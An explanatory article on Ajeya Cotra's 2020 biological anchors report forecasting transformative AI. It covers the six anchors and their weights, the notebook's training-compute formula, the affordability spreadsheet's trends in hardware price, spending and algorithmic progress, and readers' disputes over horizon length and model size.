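# The open spreadsheets and notebooks of the biological anchors report on AI timelines

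## The report's forecast and the files released with it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose causes include reducing the risks of advanced AI. It estimates when someone could first afford the computation to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world economy. Cotra posted the text on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, together with the Python notebook and Google Sheets behind her numbers, so that readers who disputed an assumption could change it and see the resulting date. The project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, though Cotra says the conclusions are her own.

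Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. She deliberately left open what the system looks like, to avoid arguments over whether a machine has feelings or whether one program or many bring the change about. She conceded that this makes the definition less concrete. For the calculation, she therefore pictures a single trained model that would set off the transition once many copies of it were deployed everywhere.

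Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast because its grants depended on the answer. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Cotra told Filan that a good case for TAI arriving in 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on AI risk and making more specific bets, since the institutions and model designs that mattered would probably already be known. If she had found no plausible way for TAI to arrive within 30 years, slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, would have become more appealing.

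Forecasts of this kind go back to the 1990s. Cotra associates them with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who, as she recalls, estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a brain-sized computer cost $1,000 or $10,000. The dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She thinks these dates were too early because a computer that can run a brain-like program is of little use until someone finds the program. Her report estimates the cost of training, which is the search for that program.

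The report measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these steps per second.) Cotra estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Her estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so she expresses the requirement as a probability distribution. The requirement then falls each year as algorithms improve. She compares it with the computation that the most willing spender could buy that year, which is the number of FLOP per dollar multiplied by the dollars that spender would put into one training run. The probability for the year is the share of the distribution that is no greater than the amount that spender could buy. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, an illustrated guide to the report, describes the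 premise as compute being a key bottleneck to AI progress, which lets a measurable quantity stand in for a vague one.

### The six anchors and their weights

The training requirement is unknown, so Cotra ties it to biological quantities that people have at least tried to estimate, and each of these links is an anchor. Four of the six anchors start from the computing power of the human brain. Her central estimate for this is 10^15 FLOP/s (written as 1e15 in the files), based on a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. She assumes that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times as much, since human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

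Three of those four differ only in effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Cotra measures this in subjective seconds, each being the amount of model processing that corresponds to one second of human thought. A model that learns to predict the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, but one that spends subjective years on a novel or a mathematical proof before an overseer judges the result gets very little feedback for the same computation, so training it takes proportionally more computation. Cotra names the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

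| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Median, FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one human brain from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 for the inefficiency of 2020 methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the brain, with a horizon of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same running cost, but only as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
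| Medium-horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the brain, with a horizon of 17 subjective minutes to 1.7 subjective weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the brain, with a horizon of 1.7 subjective weeks to 32 subjective years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

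(Cotra's text gives 8.8 subjective hours as the lower end of the long range. That looks like a slip, because 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range, and only a lower end of 1.7 weeks agrees with the long-range median of about one year that she states.)

An anchor's weight is the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation falls where that anchor puts it. Cotra reached several of the weights by subtraction. She put about 90% on the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less being enough, partly because of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program. AlphaStar was plainly more sophisticated than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons, yet its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than she estimated our ancestors' brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. She put about 80% on the long-horizon anchor's amount or less. She then gave 35% to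 the three lowest anchors together and 30% to the medium-horizon anchor, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor.

Cotra calls the long-horizon anchor her "naive" default and thinks it errs on the conservative side. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn over whole generations, so a model that learns new skills as efficiently as people do may need feedback over similar spans. But human ratings can stand in for distant consequences, a long decision can be broken into short steps of reasoning, and skills learned on tasks lasting minutes may carry over to tasks lasting days. Cotra guessed that such methods would cut a horizon of months to hours or days, so she gave the medium range the most weight. The 20% on short horizons partly reflects the views of researchers who told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of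 the cost of training. The lifetime anchor gets only 5%, partly because it implies a sizeable chance that companies could already have trained a transformative model for sums they could easily afford, and none had.

She also said how far someone else's numbers could reasonably differ from hers. She considered 25% defensible for "none of these", but not 50%. Her 80% for the long horizon or anything needing less compute could reasonably drop to about a third, but she could not see a case for much less. Readers with different views can use these ranges as a guide to which settings in the files she would still consider reasonable.

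For the remaining 10% of the probability, Cotra assumes that TAI will not arrive this century. With her weights, the probability of TAI by any year before 2100 therefore cannot exceed 90%, however cheap computation becomes. Her charts show the 10% as a hump to the right of the evolution anchor, but she placed it there arbitrarily, for illustration only, and the timelines calculation does not use it.

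### The files

One Google Drive folder contains the report's text and the files that do its calculations. Cotra split the text into four Google Docs so that they would load faster. Part 1 is titled "Overview, conceptual foundations, and runtime computation". Part 2 deals with training data and introduces the horizon length. Part 3, "Hypotheses and 2020 training computation requirements", defines the anchors and their weights. Part 4, "Timelines estimates and responses to objections", turns the training computation requirement into dates.

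| File | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| *Biological anchor hypotheses for 2020 training computation requirements*, a Python notebook in Colab (Google's service for running code in a browser) | Estimates of brain computation, model size, data needs and horizon length, with a weight for each anchor | The probability distribution of the training requirement |
| *When required computation may be affordable*, a template in Google Sheets | That distribution, with assumptions about algorithmic progress, FLOP per dollar and willingness to spend | For each year, the probability that some actor could and would pay for the training run |
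| Best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts, three Google Sheets | Cotra's own settings | Her central forecast and two variants |
| *Extrapolations of data and compute to train models*, a Google Sheet | Figures for existing models such as AlphaStar | Projections for larger models |
| *Compute price trends*, a Python notebook | Price data from a separate folder | The past trend in the price of computation |

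The forecast starts in the first notebook and ends in the affordability spreadsheet. Someone who thinks the brain does more computation than Cotra assumes has to start in the notebook and carry the result over. If their only doubt is that a company would ever pay so much for one training run, they only need to change the spreadsheet. Cotra lists the last two files in the table as supplemental materials, along with a document of appendices and a folder of figures. These hold evidence for the inputs but aren't used to calculate the forecast.

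The extrapolations spreadsheet, one of these supplemental files, has a tab with a small model for readers who believe that training will mix short and long horizons. The reader chooses a fraction, q, of the training data to assign to the skills with the shortest horizon. The same fraction of the remaining data goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a billion subjective seconds. The effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes when q is 0.8 and about 4.4 subjective years when q is 0.2, so changing one cell can move a reader from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one.

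Cotra announced the files in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she wrote that the organisation Ought had worked with her to build its forecasting platform, Elicit, into the Python model so that users could see other people's forecasts for the same inputs. An Open Philanthropy intern later added updated versions of the model files alongside the originals.

### The terms of release

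Cotra released all of this as a work in progress. She wrote in the post that her estimates were "very much in flux", that she had written most of the report before July and had not yet fully incorporated the feedback she had received since, and that she thought it might well contain errors. According to the header of Part 3, the draft was made public to gather feedback, to inform thinking in the effective altruism community (a movement seeking the most useful ways of doing good), and to allow follow-on work outside Open Philanthropy. The header also includes a warning that the text may change substantially and does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

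When Cotra released the files, she said she would prefer that people not share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. A commenter objected that this seemed to contradict posting it on a public forum, where anyone who wanted to pass it on could find it. Another reader replied that he or she thought Cotra meant one-line summaries in places that reward virality and punish nuance, and expected that she would welcome longer discussion. A third pointed out that the numbers were deep in a Google Doc that was hard to navigate, so they were unlikely to spread by accident, and thought Cotra was trusting readers not to share the report this way so that a wider range of people could review it.

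The objection is correct that nothing enforced the request. But the request only concerned how people shared the material, and anyone could still open the files. That access matters for a forecast like this because the spreadsheet shows, as a screenshot of the curve does not, that the median depends on a 30% weight for one range of horizons. Some readers complied with the request. A long summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, appeared under Ajeya Cotra's post without the report's graphs, for the reason she had given. In December 2020, a reader named Aaron copied the post to the Effective Altruism Forum with Cotra's permission, and the copy included the request unchanged.

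One reader offered to hold back a list of disagreements until the official release, but she told him there was no need, because she was prioritizing other projects and the release could take a long time.

### The headline result

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that some actor could and would pay for the training run reaches 50% in 2052. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, gives the probability from the same forecast as 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. In Cotra's sensitivity analysis, the earliest median she finds plausible is 2040 and the latest is 2080.

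An affordable training run is not yet TAI, so Cotra used her judgment to get from one date to the other. TAI could come later than 2052 if data, training environments or human feedback run short, if a trained model is too unreliable to use, or if regulation or a catastrophe stalls research. It could come earlier if a collection of specialised systems can do the job before any single model can, or if a model far better than people at some tasks and worse at others is enough. She guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out and rounded the median for TAI to 2050. The spreadsheet does not include this step. Cotra told Filan that the uncertainty it covers is considerable, though smaller than the uncertainty inside the model.

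Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the current AI boom but finds its timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. For Open Philanthropy's decisions, though, the early part of the curve mattered more than the middle. When asked about it in a comment under the post, Cotra answered that her forecast implied a 10% chance of TAI by some year between 2031 and 2036. She gave a range because the spreadsheet gives only the probability that TAI will be affordable, and she thinks its figures for the early years are somewhat too high, since researchers will have had little time to find cheaper ways to build it. Even the later end of the range agrees with the figure Karnofsky gave in 2016.

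## The notebook: from brain computation to the cost of training

For four of the six anchors, the notebook computes the training requirement with one formula, which Cotra sets out in Part 3 of the report:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. Cotra estimated the constants K and α from theory and from existing models. H is the effective horizon length, here the number of subjective seconds the model must run to process one data point. The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the formula.

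### From the brain to the size of a model

The calculation begins with Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Cotra told Filan that the central figure is based on a count of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, so the total is around 10^15 FLOP/s. Neurons may do complicated things internally, but synapses outnumber them a thousand to one, so a neuron's inner workings would have to use over a thousand times as much computation as one firing synapse to dominate the total. People who object to the figure usually say that the brain is too mysterious and impressive for such a simple count. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them not very plausible. Cotra still allows a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

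The factor of ten between a brain and a model built in 2020 is the net result of two adjustments. A transformative model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, which might save one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones. Her examples in the interview were cameras, which are bulkier than eyes and have fewer megapixels, and solar panels, which convert sunlight better than leaves but cost far more to make. She also compared existing models with animals. AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she finds it reasonable to call the program about as sophisticated as a bee. With the factor of ten, the median for F is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and the adjustment adds two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation.

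Some conversion of this kind is unavoidable because algorithms improve while the brain's computation stays the same. A forecaster who simply equated the model's computation with the brain's would have got the same requirement in 1980 as in 2020.

Measuring computation per subjective second makes fast models comparable with slow ones. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example of a person who reads three or four words a second. A language model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second performs about as much computation per subjective second as that person.

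Cotra derives P from F. In most neural networks, each parameter is used in a fixed number of operations, usually between 1 and 100, each time the network processes an input (a forward pass). The model has to make enough forward passes to keep up with a person. Synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, and matching human reaction times would take 4 to 10 passes a second. Cotra settles on a range of 0.1 to 10 passes a second. Each parameter then uses 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second has between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She considers the lower half of that range somewhat more likely, because researchers save data by keeping the parameter count down. For simplicity, the notebook copies the distribution of F and shifts it down by a factor of about 30. The median for P is 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly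 fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

Because P scales with F, an error in the brain estimate enters the result twice. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith thought, the AI model needs ten times as much computation to run and has ten times as many parameters to train. With α at 0.8, the computation needed for training rises by a factor of about 60. This is one reason to agree with Cotra, who told Filan that brain FLOP/s is the most important number in her model to get right. The fixed link between F and P is only a rough regularity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did a lot of computation with few learned parameters, while Google's GShard uses only a fraction of its parameters in each pass.

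### Data points, horizons and the worked medians

The power law K·P^α extrapolates from small models to one far larger than any that existed in 2020. Many theoretical results imply that data should grow in proportion to parameters, an α of 1, and Cotra took that as a weak starting point. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from OpenAI, suggest 0.37 or 0.74 depending on the measure, while those in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, from Baidu, suggest 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to OpenAI's results because they concern the data a model needs to reach a target accuracy. Baidu's concern the smallest amount of data that the model cannot overfit, which is less relevant here. She settled on a median α of 0.8 with a wide spread. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later put α at about 1 for language. Cotra did not model how many times training goes over the same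 data, since she expected the number to be close to one, and left that uncertainty in K.

Cotra works through one example with actual constants, estimating the cost of training a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one subjective hour (3,600 seconds) and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. She finds it unsurprising that nobody had paid this much for such a skill. The printed equation mistakenly uses 10^11 as the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but her total matches the correct count of 3 × 10^9.

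A reader who summarised the report under Cotra's post used the median estimates to calculate the training requirement for the transformative model by hand. Using a median scaling law for language models, the reader took 10^13 data points for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. Multiplying by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gives a requirement of H × 10^29 FLOP, where H is the horizon length in seconds. Cotra's distributions centre on H × 10^30 FLOP, ten times as much.

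The reader suspected that the gap arises because the notebook multiplies whole distributions, whereas a person working by hand multiplies medians. The two methods agree when the inputs are independent and each is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but they can disagree when the inputs are lopsided. Suppose two independent inputs are each 1 with a probability of 60% and 100 with a probability of 40%. Each has a median of 1, so the product of the medians is 1. But the product of the inputs is 1 only 36% of the time and 100 another 48% of the time, so its median is 100. Cotra's estimate of brain computation has a long right tail, so a similar effect should appear in the notebook, though the example doesn't show that it accounts for a factor of ten.

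The choice of constants could explain just as much. A figure of 10^13 data points implies a K of about 26, while the K of 1,700 in the video-game example would give about 6 × 10^14 data points and a requirement of H × 6 × 10^30. Cotra's central estimate lies between these two results, and a K of about 260 would reproduce it from the medians alone. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which implies a K of about 300 if each token is a data point. The result is just as sensitive to α, since raising it from 0.80 to 0.87 with K fixed multiplies the requirement for a model of the median size by ten.

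A factor of ten is small compared with the effect of H, which runs from one second to a billion seconds. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said the question is what counts as a data point, which could be a single word, a ten-minute game of StarCraft or, at the far end, the years an animal lives before it does or does not reproduce. The notebook divides the range of H into three parts of equal width on a logarithmic scale and treats every factor of ten within a part as equally likely.

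| Horizon range, subjective seconds | Median H | By hand: H × 10^29 | Centre of the distributions: H × 10^30 | Median in Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 1 to 10^3 | 32 seconds | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 | 10^31 |
| Medium, 10^3 to 10^6 | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long, 10^6 to 10^9 | 1 year | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^37 | 10^38 |

Epoch AI gives the short and long medians as 10^32 and 10^37. These figures and Cotra's differ from H × 10^30 by half an order of magnitude in opposite directions. Rounding would explain this, because 3 × 10^31 is halfway between 10^31 and 10^32 on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI and Cotra give the same medium figure.

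### The genome, lifetime and evolution anchors

The genome anchor uses the same formula, but Cotra sets P to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. Under this anchor, researchers would search for a compact, genome-like description of a mind and get feedback about once a generation, so the horizon is long. The model has 400,000 times fewer parameters than those in the neural-network anchors, so it needs about 30,000 times fewer data points. A K of 260 gives roughly 6 × 10^33 FLOP, within a factor of two of Cotra's median of 3 × 10^33.

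She doubts that researchers could soon build anything of the kind, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step instead of 1 to 100. She also tests the idea against mice, which have about as much DNA as people. If genome size set the amount of data, the model that learns video games would have cost less than $3 million to train, but no one had produced it. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon.

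For the lifetime anchor, the notebook multiplies brain FLOP/s by a billion seconds (about 32 years) and gets 10^24 FLOP. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* estimates that a training run of this size would have cost about $10 million in 2019. It also points out that Cotra counts subjective years, so a simulation at ten times human speed would take only about three years of real time. The notebook then multiplies the result by a second distribution with a median of 1,000, a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and a longer tail toward higher values. The untruncated median is therefore 10^27 FLOP. Cotra says she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. By her count, GPT-3's training amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's to about 10,000 lifetimes of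 play. She also thinks that a lifetime of learning resembles the energy needed to manufacture something, and human products tend to be three to five orders of magnitude worse than natural ones on that measure.

The evolution anchor uses no parameter count or horizon. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she puts at 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any one time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons. The multiplier for this anchor has a median of 1 and a longer tail towards less computation. Cotra sees ways to improve on evolution, such as smaller populations and clearer signals of fitness, but she kept the median at 1, partly to make up for omissions such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of creatures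 with very few neurons. She calls this a fudge, and she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) later wrote a review of criticisms of the anchor.

Like the other anchors, this one leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which a model learns. That computation is negligible for a model that works on text, images or code, but it might not be for a model that has to repeat something like natural selection in a simulated world.

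### Cutting off the cheap end and combining the curves

Some of these curves extend down to amounts of computation that companies had already bought without producing TAI, or even a model with a massive economic effect. Cotra treats this as evidence against the low end of every anchor, not just the lifetime one, so the notebook sets the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero. AlphaStar's training run was that size and cost about $1 million. The notebook applies no discount above 10^27 FLOP. Between the two, the discount shrinks evenly on a logarithmic scale, which cuts the probability at 10^25 by about half. The notebook then rescales each curve to sum to one.

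The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others'. It also raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Rescaling hides the loss, because the remaining curve looks taller and narrower, as though the anchor had become more certain. Cotra makes up for this by hand when she chooses the weights, describing the evidence against the lifetime anchor as "almost a factor of ~2", although losing 30% is closer to a factor of 1.4. Readers who enter their own weights have to make a similar reduction, or the anchors with low compute estimates will count for too much.

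Cotra told Filan that people find this step controversial. She has trouble believing that a transformative model would cost only $1 million and nobody had trained one, but if it would cost $30 billion, she learns nothing from the fact that nobody had. One reader argued under her post that it was unfair to count recent evidence only against the cheap scenarios. The reader's reasoning was that deep learning had boomed less than it should have if TAI were one order of magnitude away, but far more than it should have if TAI were fifteen away. The reader thought both updates should be small, since the market might be inefficient. The objection is a good one, because the notebook applies a discount only at the cheap end. Cotra does use AlphaStar's success as evidence that the evolution anchor's computation would probably be enough, but that affects the weights and doesn't add a discount at the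 expensive end.

Another reader asked which profitable models should appear before transformative ones became affordable. A reply suggested self-driving cars, which companies had not finished developing despite spending far more than AlphaStar's training budget. Someone else wondered how much of that money had gone into large networks, and guessed that the networks in cars were at least a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. If so, the industry had not yet tried large networks for driving, although the cut-off assumes that such attempts have already failed.

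To combine the anchors, the notebook multiplies each curve by its weight and adds the results. For example, the medium-horizon anchor has a weight of 30% and is halfway up its curve at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so it contributes 15 percentage points to the cumulative probability there. Adding the curves keeps the extremes, whereas averaging the anchors' medians would produce a single number. Part 3 is the source to use for the weights, because Epoch AI's guide swaps two of Cotra's figures, listing 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones. As a check, Cotra tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then used equal weights for only the three neural-network anchors. The median hardly moved either time, though she told Filan that equal weights for all six gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years.

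The combined curve used to have more than one peak. A reader who had seen a presentation of the work in February remembered two distinct peaks and asked whether they were still there underneath the cut-off. Cotra replied that the presentation's lifetime anchor had assumed about one human lifetime of computation. She had since raised it to about 1,000 lifetimes, because a single lifetime seemed a much less likely version of the idea. The notebook can still show the curve without the cut-off, and she said this curve now looked much smoother, with a modest bump.

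She told Filan that people who discuss timelines tend to form two camps, one expecting AI any day and one expecting it in 70 years, and that the report gives some justification for a distribution with a single hump. But the single hump depends in part on a factor of 1,000 that she chose somewhat arbitrarily. Someone who thinks one lifetime of computation is the right figure would get the second peak back, though the cut-off would then remove most of it.

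### Disputes over horizon length and model size

Readers questioned most closely the inputs with the least data behind them. One reader could not tell what the units of horizon length were. Cotra defines it as the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse, which suggests a unit of information, but she then measures it in seconds. The units in the formula are consistent. F is in FLOP per subjective second, H is in subjective seconds per data point, and K·P^α is in data points, so their product is in FLOP. The difficulty is converting data to time. The reader supposed one could do this by measuring how long a brain takes to process the same data, and called it a leap of faith. The reader also wondered what a definition about small changes to a model had to do with a quantity that seemed to measure how productively the model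 uses each data point.

Cotra explained horizons more intuitively when Filan asked whether a long horizon was just another name for noisy feedback. She said the two are different. Suppose a program learning to label photographs gets feedback on only 10% of its labels. It needs more photographs, but it can process them all at once. A robot making coffee gets no feedback until it has walked to the kitchen, put the pot on, waited and poured, and it has to do these steps in order, however clear the feedback is at the end. Cotra keeps horizon as a separate input because she trusts existing models as a guide to noise but not to horizons, which have been growing. She said that programs that played Atari games in 2015 looked about seven seconds ahead, and those that played Dota and StarCraft looked five to ten minutes ahead.

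Another reader asked where the linear relation came from. Cotra assumes that doubling the horizon doubles the training data, measured by how long the model runs. The reader expected a stranger relation, perhaps exponential or logarithmic, and suggested spreading the probability over several forms. Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was "a big deal". She said it was implicitly leading her to put more weight on short horizons and on the possibility that no anchor is enough. But she predicted that the linear rule would hold in clean, artificial cases. If someone inserted a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game, she would expect training to take twice as much computation. That is plausible, but a blank frame adds only delay. In a task that really lasts a year, the learner also has to work out which of many decisions led to the result, and the example doesn't show how the computation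 needed for that grows.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that measured scaling exponents are often very different from the value of 1 that Chinchilla found for language. It does not treat this as a refutation, because the measurements are noisy and some of the experiments were probably not optimal. But it argues that if even world-class teams get these exponents wrong, measuring a task's horizon must be hard, and it is sceptical about using the horizon to forecast. This is a particular problem for the notebook because H accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

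Readers also asked whether a model for a long task has to learn mostly from long examples. A language model, for instance, could learn most of what it needs by predicting text and then practise the long task only briefly. One reader estimated how much computation this would save for a task with a horizon ten million times longer than that of the initial training. The estimate used a scaling law for transfer between tasks, though the reader called the assumption that the law would apply here very questionable. The best strategy, training a larger model on the short task first, reduced the total computation by only a little over a factor of ten.

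Cotra's own arithmetic for mixed training allows a larger reduction. If a fraction p of the training data must come from long tasks, the effective horizon is at least p times the length of those tasks. If 1% of the data has a horizon of one year, the effective horizon is about three and a half days, which is in the medium range. If 10% does, it is over a month, which is in the long range. She started the project most sympathetic to the view that long tasks would account for most of the training computation and ended it very uncertain. By her account, a horizon of about two minutes was enough for OpenAI's Dota program to play strongly in a game that takes about 20, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

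The reader who worked through the medians by hand gave a simpler argument that the long range extends too far. A scientist who needs a year to produce one data point still works only about 2,000 hours in that year, or roughly 7 million seconds. That is near the bottom of a range that runs to a billion seconds, and the reader thought even this was a large overestimate. The argument applies if people can train a model directly on scientific work. It does not address Cotra's worry that developing the ability to learn new skills quickly may need feedback over whole generations.

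The last dispute concerns the width of the model-size distribution, which another reader had listed among the inputs to change. Cotra replied that she had first aimed for about five orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side in the final requirement, then divided it between model size and the power law according to which seemed more uncertain. She agreed that the division was fairly arbitrary. It also makes the anchors overlap, since a neural-network anchor that gives much weight to very small models overlaps with the lifetime anchor, and one that gives much weight to very large models overlaps with the evolution anchor. A reader who narrows only the range of model sizes also removes uncertainty that Cotra meant the final distribution to have, and has to widen the uncertainty in the power law to keep it.

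## The spreadsheet: from the cost of training to a probability for each year

One tab of the affordability spreadsheet contains the notebook's distribution. For each year from 2025 to 2100, the spreadsheet compares this distribution with how much computation the most willing spender could buy. The comparison depends on trends in FLOP per dollar, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. Cotra started these trends in 2025 because, according to Epoch AI, she expected spending on training runs to rise rapidly until then and grow more slowly afterwards.

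Cotra had done much less work on the trends than on the anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critique of this part of the model, quotes her warning that her numbers for the trends are "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the anchors. She expected many readers to know more about the trends than she did, and urged them to enter their own forecasts in the template.

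| Trend | Value in 2025 | Rate of change | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |
| Willingness to spend on one training run, in 2020 dollars | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest country's GDP, which grows by 3% a year |
| Algorithmic progress | Set by the user for each anchor | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 2 to 5 orders of magnitude |

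Each trend improves at a constant rate at first and then levels off below its ceiling. A logistic curve has this shape. If u is the value a trend would have reached with no ceiling, and C is the ceiling, the value on the curve is approximately

C × u / (C + u)

When u is a tenth of C, the curve is only 9% below u, so the ceiling has little effect. When u equals C, the curve is at half of C, and after that it rises slowly toward C. For FLOP per dollar, u takes 53 years to grow from 4 × 10^17 to the ceiling of 10^24, or about 21 doublings, so it reaches C in the late 2070s.

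### FLOP per dollar

Cotra's starting point is 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. She used the rental price of the V100, an Nvidia chip, at about $1 an hour, and assumed that a training run would get about a third of the chip's peak speed. The V100's peak is roughly 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a third of that for an hour comes to 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, close to her figure. Two doublings bring 10^17 to the 4 × 10^17 in the template for 2025. (Cotra raised the starting figure in 2022.)

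The doubling time of 2.5 years is a compromise between the trends of two periods. Under Moore's law, computation per dollar doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s. From 2008 to 2018, doubling took three to four years. Cotra thought the recent, slower trend was more informative, year for year, and probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, and she didn't want to extrapolate a ten-year trend over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big enough improvement on the V100 to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

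*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the argument from the longer trend weak and the argument from the A100 even weaker. It predicts that prices will keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits, and gives only a 20% chance that the trend will speed up over the next 20 years and hold that pace for another 30.

Cotra had another reason, though. She expected AI chips to make a one-time gain of about six times within five to ten years. Moving data around accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU (the type of chip used for training), and designs that kept data closer to where the chip uses it could cut total costs by a factor of three. Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could give another factor of two. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.5 years, with this sixfold gain added, the average doubling time over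 25 years is about 2.6 years. The critic's slower trend is therefore compatible with Cotra's number until about 2045. Over the full 53 years to the ceiling, the average is three years, so the disagreement matters mainly for the second half of the century.

Cotra trusted the forecast only until about 2040. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her trends with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, and quotes her view that of all her estimates the hardware ones are "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". Cotra had not read the chip industry's technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. She set the ceiling by listing the improvements she could foresee for silicon chips, but said she would bet on FLOP per dollar eventually passing it, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, if a technology such as optical computing succeeds.

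### Willingness to spend

Cotra estimated that AlphaStar's $1 million training run was the most expensive in a published paper, and that companies had probably spent $2 million to $8 million on runs they hadn't published. Her forecast of $1 billion by 2025 requires spending to double ten times from AlphaStar's level, or once every six months. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford. She wrote that several of them could budget a few hundred million dollars for a run because of promising research alone. The forecast is for when anyone first completes a $1 billion run, which could be well before anyone publishes one. Her conservative forecast is $300 million.

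For 2040, Cotra started from the money a company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had over $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies tended to be worth about ten times their cash, and she thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value to build a transformative model, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that a company could put hundreds of billions into such a project by 2040. Some of that would pay for salaries, data and smaller experiments, which in 2020 made a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, since companies would have much more reason to keep it down, and this left about $100 billion for the final run.

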